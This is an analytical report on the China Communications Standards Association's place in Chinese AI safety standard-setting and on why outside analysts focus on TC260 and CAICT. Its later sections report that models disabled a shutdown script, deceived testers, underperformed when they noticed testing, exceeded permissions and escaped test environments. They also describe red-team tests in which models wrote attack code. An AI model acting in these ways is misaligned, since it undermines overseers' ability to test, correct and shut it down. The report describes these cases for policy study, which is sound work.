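# How outside analysts see the China Communications Standards Association's role in AI safety governance

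## What CCSA is and how it helps to make AI standards

The China Communications Standards Association (CCSA) is a Chinese organisation in which telecoms operators, equipment makers, research institutes and universities agree on technical standards, which specify how a product should work or how to test it. Most of its standards cover communications, including mobile networks, optical fibre, satellites and internet protocols. Since 2018 it has also had a committee for artificial intelligence, which does early work on standards that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) may later issue. MIIT both promotes and regulates China's technology industry. CCSA is therefore a small part of the larger question of whether China's AI standards deal with severe harm from the most capable systems, such as help with weapons or loss of human control, or mainly with controlling content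 and building up industry.

### An association under government leadership

Until 1997, the Chinese state wrote the country's telecoms standards. Zhao (2018), in an English-language lecture about CCSA, calls this the "monopoly period", when the government planned, funded, drafted, approved and published each standard, and state research institutes led the work. CCSA was meant to make companies the driving force instead. The Ministry of Information Industry, MIIT's predecessor, approved the new association on 18 December 2002, with the consent of the national Standardization Administration. By April 2003, CCSA was asking for China's seat in 3GPP, the international partnership that writes mobile network standards (3GPP, 2003).

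In CCSA's *2014 年协会年度报告* (2020), the annual report for 2014, the association's leaders described it as a civil body, led by government and with companies as its main members, that works on sector standards under government direction. In practice, companies do much of the engineering and drafting, while the ministry decides which texts become official.

Only organisations can join CCSA. Its annual report for 2011, *2011年度报告* (2012), lists technical committees for internet and multimedia, wireless, transmission networks, network management and electromagnetic protection. None of these was dedicated to AI.

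The CCSA member that matters most for AI is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that tests AI models and helps to write standards. DigiChina's *China Academy for Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)* (2018), a profile from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, places it directly under MIIT. Databases are one example of how closely it works with CCSA. According to the association's January newsletter (CCSA, 2026), CAICT and other members have completed 22 association standards and three sector standards for database products. Since 2024 CCSA has also authorised a CAICT institute to test products against those standards, and 40 companies have received 55 certificates.

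CAICT can also start new work inside CCSA. In July 2025, CAICT and a Beijing university proposed a subgroup on "zero trust" security, which means designing networks to check every user and device afresh. CCSA's network and data security committee agreed, according to the August newsletter (CCSA, 2025).

### Ranks of standard, and the word *anquan*

A good deal of confusion about CCSA comes from mixing up the levels of Chinese standards. *China's Standardization in the Digital Sector* (2025), a briefing from SESEC, a European-funded project that follows Chinese standardisation, sets out five levels, three of which matter here.

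- A **national standard** applies to the whole country. The code GB marks a mandatory one and GB/T a recommended one. Only the mandatory national standards bind anyone by their own force.
- A **sector standard** comes from a ministry and covers its own industry. Telecoms sector standards carry the code YD, or YD/T where they are recommended.
- An **association standard** comes from a body such as CCSA in its own name, and companies may take it or leave it. CCSA's carry the code T/CCSA.

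CCSA has a part in all three. A chart in its report for 2014 links the association to national committees that prepare GB standards, to MIIT for the YD series, and to a series of its own. "A CCSA standard" can therefore mean either a text that CCSA issued itself or a higher-ranking text that its committees prepared and the ministry issued as its own standard.

Translation can also mislead, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Chinese officials use it for network defence, protection of personal data, prevention of accidents and control of speech. *Cybersecurity Technology* is a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of a draft national standard on training data for generative AI. According to its introductory note, *anquan* in this draft covers people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation, and the censorship of criticism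 of Communist Party rule. Counting the standards with *anquan* in the title would therefore reveal very little about how many concern severe risks from advanced AI.

### Two lines of authority

Two parts of the Chinese state have most of the influence over AI standards. One is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content and generative AI. The standards body associated with the CAC is TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which wrote China's main safety standards for generative AI.

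CCSA and CAICT both belong to the other line, which MIIT heads. CAICT also runs the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a group of companies and institutes. In December 2024 the ministry added its own committee, MIIT/TC1, to write AI sector standards. CCSA (2025) published the plan for the committee, under which CAICT would host the secretariat and supply funds. The work would cover five areas: terminology and testing; data and hardware; models; operations; and "safety governance", which includes risk identification, ethics, data security and information security. TechNode reported that the founding committee had 41 members, including people from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

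MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), the national plan for AI standards, lists the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which is CAC under its Party title, as a joint author. When MIIT/TC1 began, there was already a national AI committee, SAC/SC42, with its secretariat at a different institute under MIIT. In *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*, the European observers at SESEC saw room for competition between the two committees.

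### From a company's request to a standard

CCSA's AI committee is TC602, the Artificial Intelligence Technology and Standards Promotion Committee. It was set up in March 2018, and its members have done preparatory research for telecoms, finance and the car industry, according to SESEC's *CCSA/TC602 and MIIT/TC1 Deepen Collaboration for AI Standards and its Applications* (2025). When MIIT/TC1 was set up almost seven years later, the two committees had to divide the work. CCSA's chairman, Wen Ku, said in July 2025 that they jointly carry out the preliminary review of proposals and have a clear split of responsibilities. The two committees held their meetings in the same week.

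The fullest account of the route is SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026), which covers an AIIA meeting in Wuhan on 9 April 2026. It runs roughly like this:

1. Companies bring their needs to AIIA, which SESEC regards as the link between industry and the ministry.
2. TC602 takes up the early work, which standards people call pre-standardisation: finding out what needs a standard and what it might contain, before any formal project exists. TC602 has 14 working groups for this, and at Wuhan it invited papers.
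3. Mature results go one of two ways. They can support a sector standard at MIIT/TC1, or CCSA can turn them into an association standard.

SESEC gives no rule for the choice at the third step, which determines whether the result is a government standard or a voluntary one in CCSA's name.

In the ministry's process, a proposal next appears in a public plan. MIIT's *2025 年第三批行业标准制修订计划* (2025), a draft plan released for comment in March 2025, lists 46 voluntary AI sector standards, each with a twelve-month schedule. MIIT/TC1 was responsible for 27 of them and CCSA for none. CAICT is among the drafters of all 27 and is listed first for 15.

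One of these projects, YDCPZT0463-2025, was to define the boundaries of the AI industry. Its drafters were CAICT, AI associations from Jiangsu and Shenzhen, and a Beijing technology centre. SESEC reported that by the Wuhan meeting a year later, standards on the industry's boundaries and on classifying AI companies had been approved. The ministry's plan lists the responsible committee and the drafters but not where a proposal began, so it doesn't show TC602's share of the work or any early work CCSA may have done.

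Much of the substance may still take shape at that early stage. CCSA's satellite work, whose dates appear in its September newsletter (CCSA, 2025), offers a rough comparison. Engineers met in August 2019 to discuss standards for a new type of satellite antenna. They didn't formally propose two sector standards until 2023, and approval came in May 2024. In August 2025 a CCSA working group passed the drafts for review. Drafting with official approval took about fifteen months, after around four years of discussion and research before the proposal. AI moves faster than satellite antennas, but an outsider who looked only at an official AI project would also miss most of its history.

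MIIT/TC1 is growing quickly. At Wuhan its secretary general, Wei Kai, said it had over 1,000 member organisations, up from a little over 800 at the end of December. The committee had 23 sector standards issued and 261 in preparation. The 261 include topics still under early research as well as formal proposals, so some will presumably never become standards.

A standard can be used before it is published, and publication is not always the last step. In December 2025, MIIT/TC1 had a standard ready for testing "embodied" AI (AI that controls a robot or other physical body), but the ministry had not yet published it. CAICT's AI institute had already organised a round of tests that built on the standard, and six companies had completed them.

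### The same people on several committees

Wen Ku chairs CCSA and is an adviser to MIIT/TC1. Nan Xinsheng is a deputy secretary general of CCSA and a vice-chair of TC602. Wei Kai directs CAICT's AI institute and is secretary general of MIIT/TC1. In March 2026 he also became a vice-chair of WG9, TC260's new working group for AI safety, which Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reported the appointments.

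Wei's posts let him put forward the ministry's position in the committee that writes the main safety standards, and people who sit on both bodies can bring drafts and arguments from one to the other. But he represents CAICT in WG9, so his appointment is not evidence that CCSA texts reach TC260. Evidence of that would be a TC260 standard whose drafting history leads back to TC602.

### What CCSA's own AI standards contain

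CCSA publishes its association standards in batches. On 3 July 2024 it announced forty of them under Wen Ku's name (CCSA, 2024). They include guides to cutting carbon emissions in cement and steel, tests for data centres, a method for rating how much stuttering in mobile games annoys players, and thirteen standards on advertising and marketing, issued jointly with the China Advertising Association.

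Number 18 on the list, T/CCSA 540-2024, is a guide to evaluating the robustness of biometric recognition that uses AI. It took effect on 1 October 2024. Biometric recognition means identifying people by their faces, fingerprints, voices and the like. In ordinary engineering usage, a robust system keeps working when conditions are poor or somebody is trying to fool it. The standard sets out an overall evaluation scheme, the factors that affect robustness, and methods for each stage of a system's life. It is meant for developers, operators and outside testers.

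The public notice does not name the drafters or include the guide's text, so it does not show which attacks a tester should try or what score would count as good. The word "guide" suggests advice more than pass marks, and CCSA only "recommends" that organisations adopt the forty standards.

Nothing in the batch concerns the security of large models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. This is weak evidence about CCSA as a whole, because the numbering had reached 560 by then and a large-model standard could easily be in another batch.

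*140项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* (2025) summarizes 140 telecoms sector standards from 2024. No entry deals with the safety of large models. The closest to AI safety is probably YD/T 4994-2024, which protects users' privacy in AI applications for smartphones and similar devices. It divides responsibility among the companies in the supply chain, sorts the personal information involved into types, and sets technical requirements and an assessment method for each type. The list does not identify the committees behind the standards, so readers cannot tell from it which ones CCSA prepared.

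The ministry's March 2025 plan looks similar in this respect. Its AI titles cover digital humans, software development, agent platforms and computing clusters, and none contains the word *anquan*. A later consultation on 325 proposed sector standards did include such a title. GMT8 Press' *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publicly solicits opinions* (2025) mentions a planned standard on sharing threat intelligence for AI security governance. Threat intelligence normally means information about attackers and their methods, so this is probably a cybersecurity standard, but the title alone is weak evidence.

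CCSA's meetings also hint at what its members are working on. In July 2025, a subgroup on communication networks for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) gathered more than 60 experts to discuss fast connections, cooperation between machines and the choice of protocols for robots. The following month, CCSA hosted Chinese, Japanese and Korean standards experts in Beijing for a session on information security, and one of the five Chinese papers was on an "AI safety governance framework". TC260 had published a framework of that name in 2024, so the paper may well have presented TC260's work, with CCSA as the host.

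## Who has studied CCSA, and why most analysts look elsewhere

Most of what outsiders can learn about CCSA's AI work comes from the association's own notices, ministry plans and one European project. Three English-language studies of AI safety or AI security in China, published between October 2024 and June 2025, never mention the association, though each covers TC260, CAICT or both. One reviews Chinese bodies that resemble foreign AI safety institutes, another surveys AI security standards, and the third describes how China set up its own counterpart to those institutes.

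### The observers and their positions

SESEC has the most practical reason to watch CCSA. The European Commission, the European Free Trade Association and Europe's three official standards organisations back it, and one of those organisations, ETSI, writes telecoms standards. SESEC's *China’s AI Policies, Regulations and Standards as of 2025* (2025) lists the Commission's industry department as the main partner, with an 80% share. The project exists to promote European and international standards in China and to collect information on Chinese rules. Its priorities include communication networks and cybersecurity, alongside cosmetics and medical devices. It therefore treats Chinese standards mainly as something European companies and standards bodies will have to deal with, and severe risk from advanced AI is at most a side issue.

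SESEC does write about CCSA by name. In its article on the July 2025 meetings of TC602 and MIIT/TC1, SESEC wrote that TC602 has "always focused on" innovative AI technologies and security governance since 2018. This is better evidence of how TC602 presents itself than of what it has done, because the article names no security standard from the committee, its only stated source is a WeChat post, and much of it reads like an announcement, calling CCSA "authoritative" and describing a "closed-loop ecosystem".

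Seven months earlier, the same project had left CCSA out of its *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024), which covers only one standards committee, TC260. TC260 then had 43 AI security standards under way or planned, and SESEC advised foreign companies and other interested parties to monitor its progress closely.

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation behind the AI Safety in China newsletter, follows Chinese work on frontier risk more closely than a standards project would. It also works with CAICT, one of the institutions it covers. In March 2024 the two jointly asked, through a committee of AIIA, for examples of good practice in managing frontier AI risks, including trying to make models misbehave before releasing them and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The partnership gives Concordia AI good access to CAICT and some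 reason to think well of it, though that is not evidence of slanted reporting.

On standards, CSET and DigiChina matter largely for their translations. CSET translated two white papers by the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), another think tank under MIIT. The *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) has appendices listing China's AI security standards up to October 2019, and the *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021) lists current and planned AI standards of every kind. DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) analyses an earlier government white paper on AI standards and includes translated excerpts. Jeffrey Ding also translated part of CAICT's 2023 report on governing large models in his ChinAI newsletter.

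Analysts who don't read Chinese depend heavily on these choices, and the people who make them overlap. For example, Concordia AI organised the English version of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a draft law by Chinese scholars. DigiChina published that version, and Ben Murphy, CSET's translation lead, contributed to it. Because the group is so small, its members can easily adopt one person's view of which Chinese body deserves attention.

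The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, studies China through diplomacy and policy. For *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. The paper is about the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents China in international talks on AI safety. It names CAICT as a member with experience of testing models and credits AIIA with a set of safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies signed. It doesn't mention CCSA, but this is only weak evidence of neglect, because a telecoms standards body isn't an obvious topic for a paper about diplomacy.

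It is also not independent evidence, because Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest had written the 2024 review of Chinese counterparts to AI safety institutes, and Scott Singer had commented on it. The two omissions should count as little more than one. The evidence of neglect covers only three works, not everything that Concordia AI, CSET, DigiChina or Ding has written, or Chinese scholarship.

### The search for Chinese AI safety institutes

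The method of the 2024 review, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, should have had a fair chance of finding CCSA. Britain and the United States had set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, and China had not. Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Elmgren and Guest (2024) examined whom those institutes should approach if they wanted to talk to somebody in China.

To answer this, Elmgren and Guest started with the three main jobs of the British and American institutes: technical research (including safety tests on models), standards, and cooperation at home and abroad. They then used three methods to look for Chinese bodies that did at least one of these jobs.

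1. They went through selected English-language writing: Concordia AI's publications, Matt Sheehan's series for Carnegie on Chinese AI governance, and a chapter by the legal scholar Angela Zhang.
2. They searched in Chinese on Google and Sogou, combining the phrase for "AI safety" (人工智能安全) with words for testing, standards and international cooperation.
3. They ran similar searches on Chinese government websites.

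A body also needed close links to the state. If safety was not most of its work, it had to show more than one sign of safety activity, such as several publications.

Elmgren and Guest identified five institutions as the most promising: CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, TC260, a policy institute at Tsinghua University, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They recommended TC260 for standards. The standards chapter also covers the national AI subcommittee, SC42, and the China Electronics Standardization Association (CESA), but they judged that neither had yet done enough relevant work for a strong recommendation. CCSA's name does not appear anywhere in the review, including the footnotes and references.

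CCSA could have qualified. It works under government direction, and by 2023 it had finished or was developing several AI-related security standards. Elmgren and Guest included CESA on the basis of one published standard and one similar draft, and they don't explain why they left CCSA out. They probably never considered it, because their first search relied on what other analysts had already noticed, and their second could easily miss a standard with "face recognition" in its title instead of "AI safety".

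They also focused on fewer organizations because they were looking for partners for foreign governments, not trying to map how China makes standards. They judged even CAC, which can keep a model off the Chinese market, to be an undesirable partner because of its role in censorship.

### The white paper behind the shortlist

For standards, Elmgren and Guest took their three bodies from a May 2023 white paper, which they attribute to CESI. It is almost certainly *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* ("White Paper on AI Safety Standardization") by Yao, Shangguan and colleagues (2023). The white paper has two lists of Chinese standards, one for "AI security standards" and one for security standards "directly related to AI". The table below counts the entries in each list, with the number already published in brackets.

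| Responsible body | Level of standard | AI security | Directly related to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 | National | 2 (0) | 9 (8) |
| SC42, AI subcommittee | National | 1 (0) | 0 |
| CESA | Association | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| SC37, biometrics subcommittee | National | 0 | 7 (6) |
| CCSA | Sector | 0 | 5 (1) |
| AITISA, an AI industry alliance | Association | 0 | 5 (4) |
| Shanghai market regulator | Local | 0 | 2 (0) |

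The review covers the same three bodies as the first list. Elmgren and Guest describe them as having published standards specifically on AI safety, but only CESA had. TC260's two standards were still drafts, and SC42's was a newly approved project.

CCSA has five sector standards in the second list. Four concern face recognition and cover phones, shops that take payment by face, the protection of facial data, and data security on telecoms networks and the internet. The phone standard, YD/T 4087-2022, was the only one of the five already published. The fifth, then a new project, was to set security requirements for AI development platforms.

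That last title makes the distinction between the lists look rather weak. TC260's draft framework for the security of AI *computing* platforms counted as an AI security standard, while CCSA's requirements for AI *development* platforms did not. The texts may contain a good reason for this, but none is apparent from the titles. If the fifth standard had been in the first list, CCSA might well have had its own page in the review.

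Elmgren and Guest used the second list. They cite it for biometric standards, which they credit to SC42, although the white paper assigns them to SC37. CCSA's five entries come directly after SC37's in the same table, so a lack of sources cannot explain why the review leaves CCSA out.

People from TC260 and CESI drew up the shortlist that reached English readers, and they put TC260 and SC42 at the top. TC260's working group on big data security issued the white paper, and CESI is listed first among the twenty organisations that drafted it. CESI also houses the secretariat of SC42, according to SESEC's *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). The drafters included Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and IBM's Chinese subsidiary, but neither CAICT nor CCSA. (Elmgren and Guest cite a white paper from CESI and another from TC260, apparently without noticing that they are the same one.) None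 of this suggests that anybody left CCSA out on purpose, and the second list gives it a fair entry.

### Testing the explanations

Rank doesn't explain the review's neglect of CCSA well. National standards outrank CCSA's sector and association standards, so analysts with limited time would start with the national ones. But the review includes CESA's risk management standard, which is only an association standard, and leaves out CCSA's five sector standards.

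A narrower explanation, based on legal force, is more convincing. SESEC concentrated on TC260 because TC260 was writing standards to implement China's 2023 rules on generative AI, and SESEC thought these standards were very likely to become mandatory. Foreign companies have good reason to read such standards first. CCSA's face recognition standards did not implement the generative AI rules.

Difficulty getting the texts may partly explain why analysts ignore CCSA, but the evidence is thin, and no analyst discussed here gives it as a reason. CCSA's 2024 notice of new standards did not include the full texts. But national standards can also be hard to get. Elmgren and Guest could not obtain the drafts of two national standards on large models, or the final text of TC260's standard on the security of machine learning algorithms. They described the TC260 standard anyway, because CSET had translated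 a draft. For an English-speaking analyst, having a translation may matter more than whether the Chinese text is public.

The recent creation of MIIT/TC1 explains very little about why most analysts look elsewhere. The IAPS review could not have covered the committee, which the ministry announced two months later. Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2025) describes it as the ministry's first of this kind. But TC602 was already more than six years old when the review came out. If anything, the new committee seems to have made CCSA easier to notice, since SESEC's 2025 and 2026 articles on TC602 both discuss it together with MIIT/TC1. The change of topic from security to AI standards in general could also explain the attention to CCSA.

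Perhaps analysts interested in frontier risk overlooked CCSA because it had done little work on the subject. The 2023 list partly supports this explanation, since face recognition on phones has little to do with loss of human control. But this can't fully explain the omission, because the review gave SC42 a section even though Elmgren and Guest thought SC42's work put less emphasis on the safety of advanced AI.

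The best-supported explanation is that CAICT gets the credit. CAICT is much more visible, since it publishes long reports and had tested more than 60 models from over 30 organisations by March 2024. Elmgren and Guest discuss its standards work, including a planned guide for companies on managing legal compliance in large models. They name the CAICT centre that would lead the drafting but not the body that would issue the guide. An analyst who follows the drafters of standards will write about CAICT and may never need to mention the issuer.

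In AI for scientific research, for example, SESEC's *Standardization in AIIA* (2025) credits AIIA with designing a framework of standards and starting work on them under a national working group and CCSA, with projects on materials, chemicals and research assistants. Some of this work takes place in CCSA, but it is presented as an achievement of AIIA, which CAICT runs.

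## Whether the standards address frontier risk or content control

Analysts who disagree about whether the standards address frontier risk or content control mostly cite TC260's texts and rarely mention CCSA. The nearest evidence about CCSA comes from MIIT/TC1 and CAICT, the bodies it works with most closely on AI.

### The ministry's safety plan

On 27 March 2025, MIIT/TC1 released a draft guide to the safety standards it intended to write. The guide covers governance, infrastructure, cybersecurity, data, algorithms and models, applications, and the use of AI for security. In AI Safety in China, Concordia AI picked out several planned topics that touch on frontier risk: interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), risk classification, the safety of agents, and risk governance. The committee planned to finish its standards in two to three years. Concordia AI called this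 a promising sign but noted that the committee writes only sector standards.

The topics alone don't show what the standards will require. A risk classification could sort models by how much they would help someone build a weapon, or by how many people read their output. Interpretability research may one day reveal that a model is deceiving its users, but banks also need it to explain why a model turned down a loan.

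The two-year mark falls in early 2027, so the committee isn't late. It had issued some sector standards by April 2026, though it is unclear whether any came from the safety plan. The most visible safety project concerns the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. MIIT asked for comments on it in March 2026 as one of 121 proposed sector standards, according to a headline displayed beside 每日经济新闻's *全国网络安全标准化技术委员会发布《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》* (2026). In October, DoNews' *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026) listed the same project and another on classifying agents' interfaces. The dangers it describes are leaked data, agents that exceed their permissions, and mistaken operations.

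Work of this kind is ordinary security engineering rather than content control or, for the most part, frontier risk. Much of what the ministry does under the heading of AI safety seems to be the same. In June 2026, China's market regulator approved a series of national standards on connecting agents, meant to prevent faked identities and data leaks, and MIIT planned further standards on privacy, as 21世纪经济报道's *工信部：推进AI隐私保护等标准研制* (2026) reported. TC602 may have done early research for some of these projects, but no public source links it to a particular one.

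### What CAICT tests for

CAICT's model tests give a more concrete idea of what people in this part of the system mean by safety. CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter. In the first round, CAICT put 7,343 questions to eight models. The original benchmark's three categories were content safety, adversarial safety (how well a model withstands attempts to trick it) and application safety, with no separate category for frontier risk.

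CAICT set out its priorities in a report on 24 November 2025, weighing each risk by how severe and likely the harm is and how mature the technology is. It rates data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as a medium priority because the harm is fairly small but the leaks are likely and the technology is mature. It rates loss of control over a very advanced AI, or an AI becoming self-aware, as "medium-low" because it considers the potential harm very high but the near-term likelihood low and the technology immature. It still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for these risks, according to AI Safety in China.

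The third factor strongly affects the conclusion. Immature technology is presumably one reason CAICT considers loss of control unlikely, so the method seems to mark the risk down twice for the same reason. Someone who thinks good safeguards take years to develop could accept all of CAICT's facts and still conclude that the work should start now.

CAICT also compared Chinese safety tests with foreign ones. It found that the methods overlap, but that foreign tests emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions more, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Those laws cover privacy and copyright as well as speech. CAICT runs one of the main Chinese tests, so its comparison is an insider's description and deserves some weight.

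One of CAICT's experiments fits that description poorly. In July 2025 it published ratings of 15 open-source models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu on whether they would write dangerous or faulty code. Two were rated high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Using requests in ordinary language, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

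These tests measure misuse, and CAICT warned that such models could enable widespread autonomous cyberattacks. But a novice with working malware is still some way from carrying out a large cyberattack, so the tests cover only the lower end of frontier risk. The report didn't discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI found this surprising because CAICT's president had publicly stressed those dangers.

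Another experiment in the same report extends content control to the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, examined this reasoning in DeepSeek's R1 model. They found that 6% of it involved sensitive categories and described this as a new type of content security risk. A model could therefore fail because of its written reasoning even if its answer is acceptable.

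On 10 February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, which adds categories for particular industries, AI agents and frontier safety. The frontier safety category covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Its addition is the clearest evidence that frontier risk has entered the ministry's side of the system, but so far that evidence is mainly a list of what the benchmark is meant to test. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the list, and Concordia AI could not tell when results on the rest would appear (AI Safety in China). The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

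CAICT could propose a CCSA association standard based on any of these tests, as it and other members have done with databases. There is no sign that it has done so for the frontier category.

In July 2026 another research centre under MIIT began recruiting companies and experts to build a separate benchmark. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's 2025 standard for generative AI. Chen doesn't mention a connection, but the match seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

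If the lists are the same, the ministry's newest benchmark will largely test for risks that TC260 chose, beginning with political content. "Value alignment" would then probably mean agreement with official values, whereas AI safety researchers usually mean getting a system to pursue the goals people intend. The match also makes it harder to argue that MIIT's side, including CCSA, has its own idea of AI safety that is less concerned with speech.

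### TC260's standards and frameworks

TC260 offers a useful comparison because it has written about frontier risk several times, and its documents differ according to their purpose.

| Date | TC260 document | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Technical guidance on generative AI services | Mentioned, with no tests |
| May 2024 | Draft national standard developed from the guidance | Dropped |
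| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Included |
| January 2025 | Draft plan of 24 current and future standards | Included, mostly as future work |
| April 2025 | Three final national standards on generative AI | Absent |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Covered in more detail |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Covered, with examples of models resisting control |

The February 2024 guidance referred to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malware and biological or chemical weapons. The draft national standard omitted this reference, as did the final version, AI Safety in China reported. Concordia AI concluded that the final standards deal with the harms of models already in use.

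The main standard lists 31 risks in five categories: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and risks specific to particular fields. Companies must address them by filtering training data, adjusting the model, monitoring prompts and filtering outputs. They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. A companion standard on data labelling calls for at least 200 training examples for each risk. TC260 set no comparable figures for deception or help with weapons.

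The standard's scope partly explains this. According to CSET's translation of the final text, it mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society, and supports the process by which companies register them. A standard written for that purpose will naturally deal with what the public reads, and there is little reason for it to cover a dangerous model that a company runs only in its own laboratory.

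The frameworks do not serve that purpose and cover a much wider range of risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, examined version 2.0. That version includes the risk of terrorists using AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons or missiles, and it proposes removing sensitive data on these subjects from training. For loss of control, it suggests "circuit breakers" that people could use in extreme situations. It also includes a method for grading risks by a system's level of intelligence, use and scale.

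TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, as 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. The framework lists, among the ordinary risks of models, that they may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of a model that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of models that deliberately did worse once they noticed they were being tested. In other cases, models broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface raises the possibility that AI will improve itself at a speed and in a direction that people cannot predict or control.

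Ten months earlier, CAICT had rated the near-term likelihood of loss of control as low. The two bodies and their documents differ, but CAICT's rating now looks outdated.

Version 3.0 covers much more than frontier risk. TC260 makes innovation and development the "first priority" in its opening principles. Its list of risks includes models that output illegal information. The list also includes countries that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, which is a matter of industrial policy. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security," covers all of this.

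Testing lags behind the text. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, told state media that China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and how well safety guardrails work (央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). All three are easier to test than whether a model deliberately hides its abilities.

The gap may narrow first in standards for agents. The 2026 priorities of WG9, TC260's AI safety working group, include agent safety and guardrails. The group discussed 16 proposed national standards in May, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026) reported that after another meeting in July, standards for six fields were close to public consultation.

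TC260 has also published a 90-page study of agents that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Most of the threats are near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the study also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* interprets these proposals as a sign of some concern about loss of human control.

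A company that wants to stop an agent from deleting its customer database needs much the same controls as someone worried about an agent resisting shutdown. Standards bodies can therefore do useful work on loss of control without first agreeing on how likely it is. This is also the area where CCSA's expertise might be useful, though its subgroup on networks for agents is not known to have discussed how to keep agents under control.

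### The dispute among outside analysts

CSET (2025), in a summary of its translations, reads the generative AI standards as a response to leaders' fear that models will produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The texts support this reading well, but "objectionable" covers a wide range of content. CSET's examples for the draft of the main standard include pornography, bullying, hate speech and copyright infringement, as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Many governments would want to limit some of these.

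CSET's conclusion covers a small group of TC260 texts written for services the CAC supervises, so it provides very little evidence about CCSA. The new MIIT benchmark is better evidence that the same priorities apply on CCSA's side of the system.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, argues that Western observers are imagining a convergence on AI safety. He was responding to earlier work by Sheehan and Singer, and to a remark by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that China cares about the same safety risks. His main example is AIIA's safety pledge of December 2024, which Singer had read as a sign of agreement on catastrophic risk. Ten of the 17 companies that signed it also contributed to TC260's standards, so Colville thinks they probably understood "safety" in the pledge to mean primarily political security.

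He supports this with sample test questions that a body involved in the drafting helped create, in which advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power. He also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two named no programmes and praised the government's work instead, and the third suggested some but added official talking points.

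This is good evidence that Chinese models censor, which Sheehan and Singer don't dispute, but weaker evidence about the pledge. A company can censor its chatbot and also worry about losing control of its agents, and the pledge includes research on the safety of agents and robots. When CAICT followed up, it encouraged the companies to share their methods for evaluating risk and referred to the frontier risk policies of OpenAI and Anthropic (AI Safety in China). Colville also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the companies' intentions, which is that some AI safety writers count AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk in itself. On that view, a standard that enforces censorship adds to the danger even if it handles everything else well.

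The pledge is the only part of Colville's argument connected, indirectly, to CCSA, because AIIA brings companies' needs to TC602. But there is no evidence that CCSA had any part in the pledge or turned it into a standard.

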